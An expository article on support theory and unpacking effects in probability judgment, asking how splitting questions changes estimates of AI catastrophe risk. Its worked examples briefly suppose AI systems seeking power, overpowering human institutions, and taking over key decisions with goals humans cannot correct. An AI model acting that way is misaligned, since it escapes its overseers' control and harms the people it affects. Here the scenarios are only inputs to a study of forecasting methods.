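# Unpacking effects and support theory in probability estimates for AI risk arguments

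## Events, descriptions and chains of premises

The unpacking effect is a change in the probability people give to an event when its description lists the event's parts. One event, such as a death from natural causes, can be described in many ways. "A natural cause" is a packed description, which names the event as a whole. "Heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" is an unpacked description, which lists some of the ways the event can happen and ends with a catch-all for the rest. Both phrases cover the same deaths, so under the rules of probability they should get the same number. People often give them different numbers, and Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a psychological theory of probability judgment around that fact in *Support Theory*.

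The effect matters for estimates of the risk that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, because many of those estimates come from splitting the path to catastrophe into steps. Suppose two people hold the same beliefs about AI. An interviewer asks the first how likely a catastrophe is, and the answer is a direct estimate. The interviewer asks the second for the probability of each step that would lead to the catastrophe, then multiplies the answers to get a product estimate. Despite the shared beliefs, one estimate can be several times the other.

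Forecasts that the company Good Judgment gathered from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, suggest how widely estimates can vary. The forecasters assessed the six-premise argument in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that the panel gave a 1% probability that all six premises are true. Multiplying the panel's median for each premise gives about 0.2%. The panel answered 6% to a separate, direct question about catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070.

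Some of the thirtyfold spread between these figures has causes other than splitting. The 6% covers a longer period, uses different definitions and applies only if general AI arrives by 2070, which the panel thought 40% likely. A product of medians can also differ from the median of the individual forecasters' products, even if every forecaster reasons perfectly. Controlled experiments are needed to measure how much the form of a question alone changes people's estimates.

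### Steps joined by "and"

The conditional probability of B given A, or P(B | A) for short, is the probability of B within the cases where A holds. It leads straight to the multiplication rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

A longer chain works the same way, with each new step conditional on all the steps before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

A chain of premises is a list of steps that must all hold for a conclusion. In a simple example, companies build AI systems that could overpower human institutions if the systems tried (probability 0.8). Given that, some of the systems do try (0.7). Given both, people fail to stop them (0.5). Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, companies build such systems in 800, some of the systems try to take power in 560 of those, and people fail to stop them in 280 of those 560. The product estimate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28.

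The rule does not require the steps to be independent, but each probability must be conditional on all the earlier steps. The third probability therefore applies only to the 560 futures that have passed the first two steps. A forecaster who also counts more hopeful futures that were already excluded, and so gives 0.3 where 0.5 was the right figure, ends up with about 0.17 for the whole chain instead of 0.28. The 0.28 is the probability that all three steps hold. If AI could also cause a catastrophe in some way that skips a step, 0.28 is a lower limit on the probability of catastrophe.

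Splitting a step further should not change the final estimate. "People fail to stop them" means that the first attempt fails and that every later attempt fails too. A forecaster who gives the whole step 0.5 might give 0.625 to the first failure and 0.8 to the later failures given the first, which multiply to 0.5. But hardly anyone has a figure like 0.625 in mind before being asked. If the forecaster answers the two questions with 0.7 and 0.9, the probability of the whole chain rises from 0.28 to about 0.35. If the answers are 0.5 and 0.7, it falls to about 0.20. Probability theory determines how the numbers should relate to one another, but whether people's answers follow it is a question for psychology.

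### Alternatives joined by "or"

The other way to split an event is to list the different ways it can happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, give the example of an unmarried man in the next seat on a plane. Either he is a bachelor or he is divorced or widowed. These are sub-events: mutually exclusive ways for the larger event to happen. Mutually exclusive means that no two of them can be true together, and under that condition the addition rule applies:

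P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

If the probability that a man is a bachelor is 0.30 and the probability that he is divorced or widowed is 0.15, the probability that he is unmarried is 0.45. We can add the two probabilities because the two descriptions can't both be true of him. "Late because of traffic" and "late because of rain" can both be true of the same morning, so adding their probabilities would count that morning twice.

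Discussions of unpacking often conflate "or" splits with "and" splits. The parts of an "or" split are each at most as probable as the whole and add up to it, whereas the steps of an "and" split are each at least as probable as the whole and multiply to give it. Most unpacking experiments study "or" splits. Brenner and Koehler, writing within support theory, describe unpacking as turning an implicit disjunction into an explicit one, an "or" statement that lists its components. Most arguments about AI risk use "and" splits, so the finding that people assign too much probability to a list of causes of death can't be applied to a list of premises without further argument.

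Some AI arguments use both kinds. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title borrows the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, draw a tree with four forks. Transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work better than people, arrives with probability p₁. Given that, it takes over the key decisions with probability p₂. Given a takeover, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, it may still be unable to correct them when circumstances change, with probability p₄. Two paths end in doom. Multiplication gives the probability of each path, and addition joins the paths:

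p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With every fork at 0.5, the first path has probability 0.125 and the second 0.0625, for a total of about 19%. In another illustration, the two economists set the forks at 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which describes a very different future but gives almost the same total, about 20%. The fork values are their own guesses, and they knew of no study that had asked experts for them.

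Growiec and Prettner also add up the ways in which doom fails to happen: no transformative AI, AI without a takeover, or a takeover by AI with good and correctable goals. With every fork at 0.5, these have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.0625, which sum to the remaining 81%. The same can be done with any chain. In the three-step example, 200 of the 1,000 futures drop out at the first step, 240 at the second and 280 at the third, so catastrophe is avoided in 720. A list of steps to catastrophe joined by "and" therefore also implies a list of escapes joined by "or". The "or" experiments may then bear indirectly on chains, because anyone who takes a forecaster through the premises also points out each place where the chain could fail.

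### Coherent and incoherent numbers

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability theory. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Someone who gives 0.9 to rain tomorrow and 0.1 to no rain is coherent whether or not it rains. Tversky and Kahneman point out that, outside games of chance, the theory constrains how probabilities relate to each other but does not determine the probability of an uncertain event. Coherence is a weak requirement, but it is useful for events that have never happened because an observer can check it without waiting for the outcome.

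Probability judgments are subadditive when people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts, and superadditive when they give it a higher one. Suppose someone gives 0.30 to a man being a "bachelor" and 0.15 to his being "divorced or widowed", but 0.40 to his being unmarried. These judgments are subadditive because 0.40 is less than the sum of the parts, 0.45. An answer of 0.50 would make them superadditive. In either case, at least one of the three numbers has to change for the judgments to be coherent, but the arithmetic doesn't show which. The packed answer of 0.40 may be too low because the person forgot about widowers, or the parts may be too high because the person overestimated each one.

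Strictly, both terms apply only to "or" splits. For a chain, the comparison is between the product of the estimates for its steps and the direct estimate of the conclusion. A direct estimate of 0.40 and a product of 0.28 may be coherent, since the direct estimate can include routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out. A direct estimate of 0.10 and the same product are incoherent if the steps really do lead to the conclusion and one person gave both numbers at the same time, because one route to catastrophe would then be more probable than catastrophe itself.

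### The conjunction fallacy

That last mistake breaks the conjunction rule, which Tversky and Kahneman call perhaps the simplest law of probability. Under this rule, "A and B" cannot be more probable than B, because every case of both is also a case of B. In July 1982, they tested whether 115 participants in the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, followed the rule. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would completely suspend relations in that year. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

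The geometric mean (an average suited to numbers that range over several orders of magnitude) was 0.14% for the first group's answers and 0.47% for the second's. So the detailed scenario got more than three times the probability of the broader event that contains it. The effect was smaller for a question about oil. The estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was narrower because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise.

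Each forecaster in Istanbul answered only one version of the question, so the result does not show that any of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman call a violation that appears between groups a conjunction error, and use "conjunction fallacy" for a violation by people who compare the two statements directly. The Istanbul result therefore allows a milder reading. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had not considered, and people with more in mind can reasonably give a different number. But if the reminder was useful, the first group's 0.14% was too low because they lacked it, and the wording of the question still changed the answer.

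The best-known evidence for the conjunction fallacy itself is the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates a sketch of an outspoken, single woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option. Perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tried to prevent that reading by having 119 other students rate the probability of each statement on a scale, which gives less reason to treat the two as alternatives, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. When the first statement was changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the share favoring the conjunction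 fell to 57%. Misreading may explain part of the effect, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

Linda's feminism fits her description, while the invasion of Poland supplies a cause for the diplomatic break. Another experiment shows how much a causal link contributes. Of 115 students, 58% judged it more probable that a randomly chosen Mr. F. had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr. G., the figure dropped to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people naturally consider how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher conditional probability raises their estimate for the two together. An invasion would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and the forecasters may have substituted that probability for the much smaller probability that both would happen.

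People make a corresponding error with "or" statements. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly rate "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts. The pattern fitted averaging, in which adding an unlikely alternative to a likely one lowers the rating. But averaging cannot fully explain the "and" errors, because an average lies between its components, and 48% of students ranked a conjunction above both of its parts in Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a college runner.

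The Istanbul forecasters gave a single probability to a whole scenario, so their result does not show how reliable product estimates are. If they had estimated the chance of an invasion and the chance of a diplomatic break given an invasion, then multiplied the two, the product could not have exceeded their estimate for the invasion. It could still have exceeded the estimate they would have given for a diplomatic break alone. Tversky and Kahneman say that decomposition and calculation offer "some protection" against conjunction errors, but that outside games of chance some intuitive element always remains.

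They warn that judging probability by scenario favours outcomes that come about through a sequence of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Their example of the first is the success of a plan, and their example of the second is the failure of a careful plan. An AI catastrophe can be described either way. People may overestimate its probability when it is vividly described as a machine's successful bid for power, which is a sequence of steps. They may underestimate it when it is described as a failure of safeguards, which has many separate causes. Growiec and Prettner lean toward the second description when they write that there is one way to specify an AI's goals correctly and many ways to get them wrong.

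The most direct evidence on chains in Tversky and Kahneman's paper is older work that they summarise in passing. Several investigators had asked people for the probability of a conjunction and for the probabilities that should multiply to it. The direct estimate was generally higher than the product. Tversky and Kahneman describe this as overestimating the conjunction, but the gap alone does not show which estimate was wrong. People may equally have set their conditional probabilities too low.

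## Support theory and the experiments in which splitting raises a probability

Engineers often study how a system could fail by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that puts the failure at the top and sorts its possible causes into branches below. A fault tree is an "or" split, and it usually ends with a catch-all branch. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of their 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein drew several versions of a tree for a car that will not start and recorded how people's estimates changed between versions.

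### The car that will not start

The full tree had seven branches. Six were for specific kinds of cause: too little battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. The seventh was for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car fails to start and divided them among the branches. Other participants did the same with a tree without three of the named branches. Removing branches doesn't change why cars fail to start, so the cases that belonged to the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems".

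People who saw the full tree put 19.5 of the 100 cases under the starting system, 14.4 under ignition, 5.1 under vandalism and 7.8 under "all other problems". When the tree lacked the first three, the catch-all should therefore have received 46.8 cases, but it received only 14. People instead gave most of these cases to the causes still listed. The battery, for example, received 43.2 cases instead of 26.4.

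Fischhoff and his colleagues repeated the test with experienced garage mechanics, who almost certainly knew that ignition systems fail. The mechanics did better than the students, but their estimate for the catch-all still rose only about half as much as it should have. In a later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

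Forgetting is only one possible explanation for the shortfall. People might assume that a competent designer lists the important causes, so anything missing must be minor. They might also classify causes differently. Once the starting-system branch is gone, a corroded cable that belonged there can reasonably go under "battery". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tried to separate these explanations. They varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree, and observed which causes people could produce themselves and how they sorted causes into categories. They concluded that estimates of this kind are broadly threatened because some causes come to mind more easily than others, and that ambiguous branches worsen the problem when the designer can't remove the ambiguity. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but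 those expectations accounted for none of the shortfall.

Two of the 1978 findings concern trees with nothing missing. When Fischhoff and his colleagues added detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches, estimates changed only a little. When they presented one branch as two separate branches, people gave its causes more importance in total. Both changes put more specific causes in front of the reader. But a branch with extra detail still gets one number, whereas the two halves of a split branch get a number each, and this seems to have mattered more than the detail did. (A split branch also takes up two places on the list instead of one, which may itself attract probability.)

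### Probability as a share of support

In *Support Theory*, sixteen years after the fault-tree paper, Tversky and Koehler proposed a general account of such results. They assume that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses, and not to the events themselves. Each hypothesis H has a support, s(H), which is the strength of the evidence that a person perceives for it. Support can come from data, such as the local homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student resembles the person's idea of an engineer. The judged probability that H is true and an alternative A is not, given that exactly one of them is, equals H's share of the total support:

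P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

H is the focal hypothesis, the one the question is about. If H has a support of 60 and the alternative has 40, the judged probability of H is 60/(60 + 40), or 0.60. The units are arbitrary, since doubling both numbers gives the same probability.

The incoherence comes from a second assumption, the unpacking principle, rather than from the formula alone. The principle states that a more detailed description of an event generally has at least as much support as a packed one. If unpacking H raises its support from 60 to 80 while the alternative's stays at 40, the judged probability of H rises from 0.60 to 80/120, or 0.67. If only the alternative is unpacked, and its support rises from 40 to 60, the judged probability of H falls to 60/120, or 0.50. The evidence and the event are the same in both cases. Unpacking both sides gives 80/140, or 0.57, which is close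 to the original 0.60. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) compare the principle to measuring a coastline, whose length increases as the map becomes more detailed.

With only two hypotheses, the theory implies that people's probabilities sum to 1, whatever the supports are. Swapping the focal hypothesis and the alternative leaves the denominator unchanged, so 0.60 for H goes with 0.40 for A. With three or more possibilities, the sum can exceed 1, because a question about any one of them sets it against a packed "anything else". Suppose three outcomes each have a support of 30. For any one outcome, the other two would have a combined support of 60 if a person considered each separately. If they have only 40 when packed into "not this one", each outcome gets a probability of 30/70, or about 0.43, and the three probabilities sum to about 1.29.

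Redelmeier and colleagues tested the prediction for pairs on 149 medical students, who read about a patient in hospital with a heart attack. Half estimated the probability that the patient would survive the stay, and half the probability that the patient would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. Physicians who each judged one of four more finely divided outcomes for the same patient gave averages that added up to far more than 100%. This contrast is evidence against the simple idea that people inflate whatever a question asks about, because "survive" and "die" would then also have added up to more than 100%.

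### Causes of death and telephone digits

In Tversky and Koehler's best-known experiment, some people estimated the probability that a death in the United States was due to a natural cause, and their average answer was 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

Splitting the event raised the estimate and brought it closer to the truth. More than nine in ten American deaths are due to natural causes, so both estimates were too low.

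One objection to these experiments is that a question can convey information. If a researcher asks about deaths from cancer, a sensible person may infer that cancer kills many people and raise their estimate. Tversky and Koehler answered this objection by letting chance choose the question. They asked people to write down the last digit of their telephone number and then estimate the percentage of American married couples with exactly that many children, so each person knew that nobody had picked the number for a reason.

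The average estimates for zero through nine children added up to 199%. Unlike with the causes of death, the parts must have been too high, because the true shares cannot total more than 100%. The estimates for zero, one, two and three children alone came to 145%, so the excess cannot be due only to people writing 5% for rare family sizes, such as nine children, when they mean "hardly any".

So people can overestimate parts that they judge one at a time even without a hint from the researcher. The telephone experiment doesn't settle whether hints matter when a single question lists the parts. In "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause", the choice to mention heart disease could itself be a hint.

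Tversky and Koehler also found that subadditivity was weaker when people judged frequencies than when they judged the probability of a single case. Asking how many people in a population die of a disease therefore gives more coherent answers than asking how likely it is that one person died of it. Asking for frequencies does not eliminate subadditivity, though, since it also appeared in the telephone question, which asked for a percentage of couples.

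### When the evidence favors every possibility

If only one person committed a crime, a clue that makes one suspect more likely to be guilty must make the others less likely to be. Support has no such restriction, because a clue can make every suspect look more guilty. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, used this difference to predict when subadditivity should be large and when it should be small.

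In their first experiment, 115 Stanford University students and staff read about college students who each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The only other information about each student was one course they had taken. Participants estimated the probability of each major for each of four courses, making 16 judgments in all. The instructions pointed out that a 35% probability of one major means a 65% probability of some other major. Questions about the same course named different students and were mixed with questions about other courses, so that participants would not feel pushed to make their four probabilities add up to 1. Only 7 of the 115 had totals of 1 or less.

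Koehler and colleagues describe the excess with a discounting weight, w, between 0 and 1. When a person judges economics, the support for "not economics" is w times the total support that political science, psychology and sociology would have if the person considered each separately. If all four majors have equal support, the formula gives each a probability of 1/(1 + 3w), which is 25% each and 100% in total when w = 1, and 40% each and 160% in total when w = 0.5.

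The weight need not be the same for every question. Koehler and colleagues propose that it falls as the evidence for the focal hypothesis grows:

w = 1 − b × s(A)

Here A is the focal major and b is a positive constant. The idea is that someone with good evidence for psychology puts less effort into thinking about what else the student might be studying. If b is 0.05 and every major has a support of 4, w is 0.8, each major gets about 29%, and the total is about 118%. If every major has a support of 8 instead, w is 0.6, each gets about 36%, and the total is about 143%. With a constant weight, doubling all the supports would not have changed the probabilities.

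The test needed a measure of support that did not come from the probability judgments, so a separate group of 46 students rated how closely each course was related to each major, on a scale from 0 to 10. Statistics scored between 6.2 and 8.7 for the four majors, and modern physics between 1.6 and 2.5. Western Civilization was also close to all four, and French Literature was distant from all four. As predicted, the probability totals were higher for statistics and Western Civilization than for physics and French Literature. A coherent judge's total would be 100% for any course. The participants instead treated a course related to all four social science majors as evidence for each one, without lowering their probabilities for the other three to compensate.

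This counts against some older alternatives to ordinary probability theory. In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions (1976), a person with little evidence can leave some belief uncommitted, so the numbers given to an exhaustive list may add up to less than 1 and approach 1 as evidence accumulates. Koehler and colleagues point out that their participants' numbers added up to more than 1, and that the excess grew when the evidence was stronger. Shafer proposed a logic of evidence, not a description of how people think, so the result does not refute his theory on its own terms. Four further experiments used other judgments, including relative frequencies and the guilt of suspects in two crime stories, and the linear rule for w fitted the answers well in all of them.

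Supporters of the theory usually give two explanations for why unpacking works, memory and salience. A detailed description reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked, and people give more weight to a possibility when the question mentions it, even if they already knew about it. Salience better explains the totals in the Stanford experiment on college majors, because participants had the full list of four majors from the start and are unlikely to have forgotten that sociology existed. In the experiment with the car that will not start, people had to supply the missing causes themselves, so memory plainly played a part.

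### Naming the parts and judging them separately

So far "unpacking" has covered two different things that a questioner can do. One is to name the parts of an event within a single question. The other is to ask for a separate number for each part and add the numbers afterward. Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky distinguished the two in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997), which revised support theory. Implicit subadditivity is the gap between a packed description and an "or" statement that names the parts. Explicit subadditivity is the gap between that "or" statement and the sum of the parts when people judge them separately. If H is homicide, Ha is homicide by an acquaintance and Hs is homicide by a stranger, the revised theory assumes that

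s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs)

In the 1994 version, the last two terms were equal, so all of the increase in support came from naming the parts. The revision allows a further increase when people judge the parts separately.

A numerical example shows how the two gaps combine. Suppose the alternative is accidental death, with a support of 40. "Homicide" has a support of 60, "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" has 70, and the two kinds of homicide have 45 and 35 when judged separately. The probability is then 60/100, or 0.60, for the packed description and 70/110, or about 0.64, for the "or" statement. If people give full weight to everything else when they judge each part, the parts get 45/120 and 35/120, which add up to about 0.67. If they discount everything else, as they did with the college majors, the sum is higher still.

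An "or" statement can have less support than its parts combined, apparently because people avoid the work of adding. They may instead form one overall impression of the statement, in effect packing it up again. Rottenstreich and Tversky also suggest that people start from their estimate for one part and adjust upward for the others, but not far enough.

The distinction matters in practice for anyone estimating a risk. A survey might ask for the probability of a disaster "through war, accident or any other cause", or ask for the probability of each cause and add up the answers. The first design is subject only to implicit subadditivity, while the second can be subject to both kinds. It is the experiments asking for separate probabilities that have produced totals like 199%. Random error in people's answers may account for part of such totals, but the excess appears readily whatever its cause.

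Implicit subadditivity has been harder to find. Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted it three times and observed it twice. In the homicide question, people gave a higher probability to death "from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to death "from homicide". In a question about a trial, people thought it more likely that the trial would end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than that it would "not result in a guilty verdict". Memory could explain both results. Few people think of a hung jury unprompted, and the word "acquaintance" may bring to mind crimes of passion that "homicide" does not.

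Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, looked for the same effect and did not find it. Their participants, 162 first-year students in England and North Carolina, read short sketches of people such as Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group estimated how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Another estimated how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets". Across the sketches, the average estimate was 56.2% for the packed wording, which named no example, and 57.3% for wording that named a typical example like the tarantula. This difference could easily be due to chance, although an analysis that compared the sketches instead of the students suggested a slight increase. Naming an untypical example, such as horses, lowered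 the estimates.

Another group memorized a list of words that included "tarantulas" and then answered the packed question. Their average was 55.1%, so having the example fresh in memory did not raise the estimate either. Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that implicit subadditivity is not robust, and report that they had consistently failed to find it in earlier studies. They think people who hear a packed description already think of its typical instances, so naming one does not raise the estimate.

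The 162 students were split into five groups, so each average comes from about thirty people, too few to rule out an increase of several points. The choice of examples also matters, because people asked which pets a child might hate will probably think of spiders without help, whereas a hung jury is realistic but easy to overlook. The two sets of results are compatible if naming a part raises the estimate mainly when the part is plausible and people would otherwise have missed it. As Hadjichristidis and colleagues observe, Rottenstreich and Tversky explain their own successes in a similar way. This explanation makes the effect much less general than the unpacking principle suggests.

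## Experiments in which splitting lowers a probability

Under support theory's unpacking principle, a more detailed description of an event can raise its support or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. In 1999, Constantinos Hadjichristidis and four other psychologists tried a variation on the question about causes of death. They asked some students for the probability of "death from a natural cause" and others for that of "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Hadjichristidis and colleagues recall in their paper about Sarah and her pets that the students who read the longer description gave lower estimates. This is implicit superadditivity, the reverse of the effect that Rottenstreich and Tversky had predicted. If these students put natural deaths well below the true share, as Tversky and Koehler's participants did, mentioning asthma and the flu made their estimates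 even less accurate.

### Typical and atypical examples

Asthma and the flu kill people, but few people think of them first when they hear "a natural cause". They are atypical, meaning they represent their category poorly. The experiment about Sarah compared typical and atypical examples. One group estimated how likely she was to hate "horses or some other types of pets (as opposed to loving all pets)". Across all the sketches, estimates averaged 44.6% when the wording named an atypical example, nearly 12 points below the average for the packed wording. Naming a typical example, such as tarantulas, made almost no difference.

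Another group memorized a list of words that included "horses" and then answered the packed question. Their estimates averaged 55.0%, so having horses in mind was not enough to lower the estimate without the question mentioning them.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern. One of their questions described a businessman as doing business with a European country or, in the unpacked version, with "England, France, or some other European country". Typical examples left people's estimates unchanged, and atypical ones lowered them. People also thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Rottenstreich had co-written the 1997 revision of support theory, but he and his colleagues concluded that the theory could not account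 for these findings as it stood.

### Reading a description through its examples

Sloman and colleagues propose that this pattern occurs because people interpret descriptions narrowly. When asked about "a disease", people think of a few typical ones, such as cancer and heart attacks, rather than every disease, and judge the whole category by those. When the question names pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, people think mainly of these three instead of cancer. The catch-all "any other disease" still covers cancer but has little influence on the answer.

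Suppose the diseases that come to mind unprompted have a support of 60 and all other causes of death have 40. The support formula then gives a judged probability of death from disease of 60/100, or 0.60. If the three named diseases replace the ones that came to mind and have a support of only 35, the probability falls to 35/75, or about 0.47. Support theory rules this out because it assumes that people add named examples to whatever they were already considering.

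The account also explains why typical examples don't change the estimate, since they replace only themselves. Atypical examples that give the event little support lower the estimate, while those that give it more support than the examples they replace should raise it.

Averaging could produce the same fall. If people average the support for "horses" with the support for "some other types of pets", the weak example lowers the result. Hadjichristidis and colleagues mention this possibility and cite an experiment by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood that favors it. Participants read about Linda, who was outspoken and socially conscious, and judged her more likely to be a journalist than to be "a journalist or a realtor". If they had added the support for the two jobs, including the second could not have lowered the total. The reversal did not occur when the question was about a randomly selected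 American, so people may average when they judge by resemblance and add when they think about frequencies. The pet experiment can't distinguish averaging from replacement, because both explanations predict its results.

A less interesting explanation is that people misunderstand the question. Someone who reads "horses or some other types of pets" may suspect that the questioner has an unusual set of animals in mind, and could then reasonably give a different answer. Hadjichristidis and his colleagues tried to prevent this by stating the alternative, "loving all pets", in every version. That makes the intended meaning clear to a careful reader, but it does not show how the students read the question.

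### Similar and diverse examples

Later experiments on a different effect also tested directly for misreading. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked some Italian participants about events such as a businessman traveling to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", and gave others the list "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". The researchers had used pilot studies to match the two sets of cities for typicality and support, so under the 2004 account both lists should have received the same probability.

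In the first experiment, which used twelve events, the averages correspond to about 49% for lists of similar examples and 55% for lists of diverse ones. The average for a packed description with no examples fell in between. A repeat with 131 people gave about 49% and 54%. A larger experiment, with 494 people and a preregistered analysis plan, used only cars and illnesses and found a gap of about five points.

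To check for misreading, the researchers showed 102 other people a prediction, such as that Maria had gone on vacation to "Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country", and asked whether certain facts, such as a vacation in Denmark, supported it. People who had read similar examples made more mistakes overall than people who had read diverse ones. The two groups clearly differed on three of the twelve categories, all of them vague (presents for a mother, scientific fields and organized family activities). However, the size of the diversity effect in the probability judgments did not differ reliably between these three categories and the other nine. Misreading therefore occurs but does not seem to be the main cause of the effect.

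The final experiment used a precisely defined category. A lottery has tickets numbered 1 to 100, and someone has bought every ticket above 50, so the chance of winning is exactly one half. Some participants rated the probability that this person would win with "#70, #72, #74 or any other of their lottery tickets". For others, the listed numbers were 57, 74 and 89. On a six-point scale, the average rating was 3.68 for the first list and 3.98 for the second. The difference is small, but the two questions clearly covered the same tickets.

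Hadjichristidis and his co-authors had expected diverse examples to remind people of more of the category. In the experiment on cars and illnesses, participants had 45 seconds to list further examples. Those who had read a diverse list produced about as many as the others, from slightly more subcategories (2.99 on average, against 2.76), but neither measure explained the higher probabilities they gave. A varied set of examples may resemble the whole category more closely. Whatever the cause, typicality and support alone do not determine how a list of examples affects an estimate.

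### The effort of reading

A longer description also takes more work to read. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that unpacking can often make an event seem less likely, and they attributed the drop to this extra effort. People tend to judge a statement more likely when it is easier to process, and added detail makes an event seem less simple.

On this account, unpacking can raise an estimate by reminding people of possibilities they had missed, but it also lowers the estimate by making the description harder to take in. The fall should be most noticeable when the details already come to mind easily, because there is little left to remind people of. Redden and Frederick report this pattern. The same reasoning helps explain why mentioning a hung jury raised estimates in the question about a trial.

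The effort account and the narrow-interpretation account differ on what happens when a description names typical examples, which people already have in mind. Naming them should lower the estimate if effort matters, and leave it unchanged if people merely interpret descriptions through the examples given. The estimate stayed the same in both the pet experiment and the 2004 experiments. However, those descriptions named only a few examples and may not have been hard enough to read for any effect of effort to show. A long list of familiar possibilities would be a better test.

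### When the parts come with probabilities

In all these experiments, people estimated the probabilities themselves. Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) instead told people either the probability of every route to an outcome or only the total, then asked how likely the outcome was. In 13 experiments, people who saw the separate probabilities judged the outcome less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor call this the Unlikelihood Effect.

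In one scenario, everyone read that a person has a 58% chance of a flea bite that causes a bacterial infection. One group then read that all of these infections come from a single kind of flea. The other group read about seven kinds, each with its own probability, such as 8% or 10%, and the seven added up to 58%. Both groups rated the likelihood of infection on a slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", and the second group gave lower ratings. Karmarkar and Kupor argue that a series of low numbers prompts thoughts about the outcome being unlikely.

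Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed the data and found that most people who saw several probabilities still answered close to the true total. In most of the experiments, a small minority with extremely low answers accounted for much of the difference between the groups. Averaging the probabilities instead of adding them would explain such answers, because the average for the seven fleas is only about 8%. In five of the original experiments, people who saw the separate probabilities had to work out the total themselves. In the experiment that asked people to list their thoughts, 77% listed none about the outcome being unlikely.

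Six new experiments at least partly supported this explanation. When Ingendahl and colleagues asked people to explain their answers to the flea question, the effect was large among those who did not mention the 58% and absent among those who did. In a separate experiment with the standard question, the effect was 0.70 standard deviations. It shrank to 0.23 in another experiment that added a pie chart, and disappeared in a third that began with a similar problem about car ownership, in which people had to add percentages.

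Confusion about the arithmetic explains only part of the effect. In a scenario about vitamin deficiency, with 21 probabilities that summed to 96%, a pie chart reduced the gap only from 1.39 to 0.87 standard deviations. A scenario about pollen had just two probabilities, 46% and 40%, and everyone first read that the total was 86%. People who saw the two parts still gave clearly lower answers, and practice at adding reduced the gap without closing it. Ingendahl and his colleagues consider the effect robust but do not think it reflects a general shift in how everyone perceives the risk.

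These experiments test how people read someone else's breakdown of a risk, not how they estimate a risk themselves. The same person might err in opposite directions on the two tasks, giving inflated probabilities when asked about each of seven parts separately but underestimating the total when shown seven published figures.

### Complementary statements that add up to less than 1

Support theory requires the probabilities people give to two statements to add up to 1 if exactly one of the statements is true, and the medical students' estimates of survival and death very nearly did. But *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, 1999) reported conditions under which the judged probabilities of an exhaustive set of possibilities add up to less than 1. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe these as cases with only two possibilities, each with little support.

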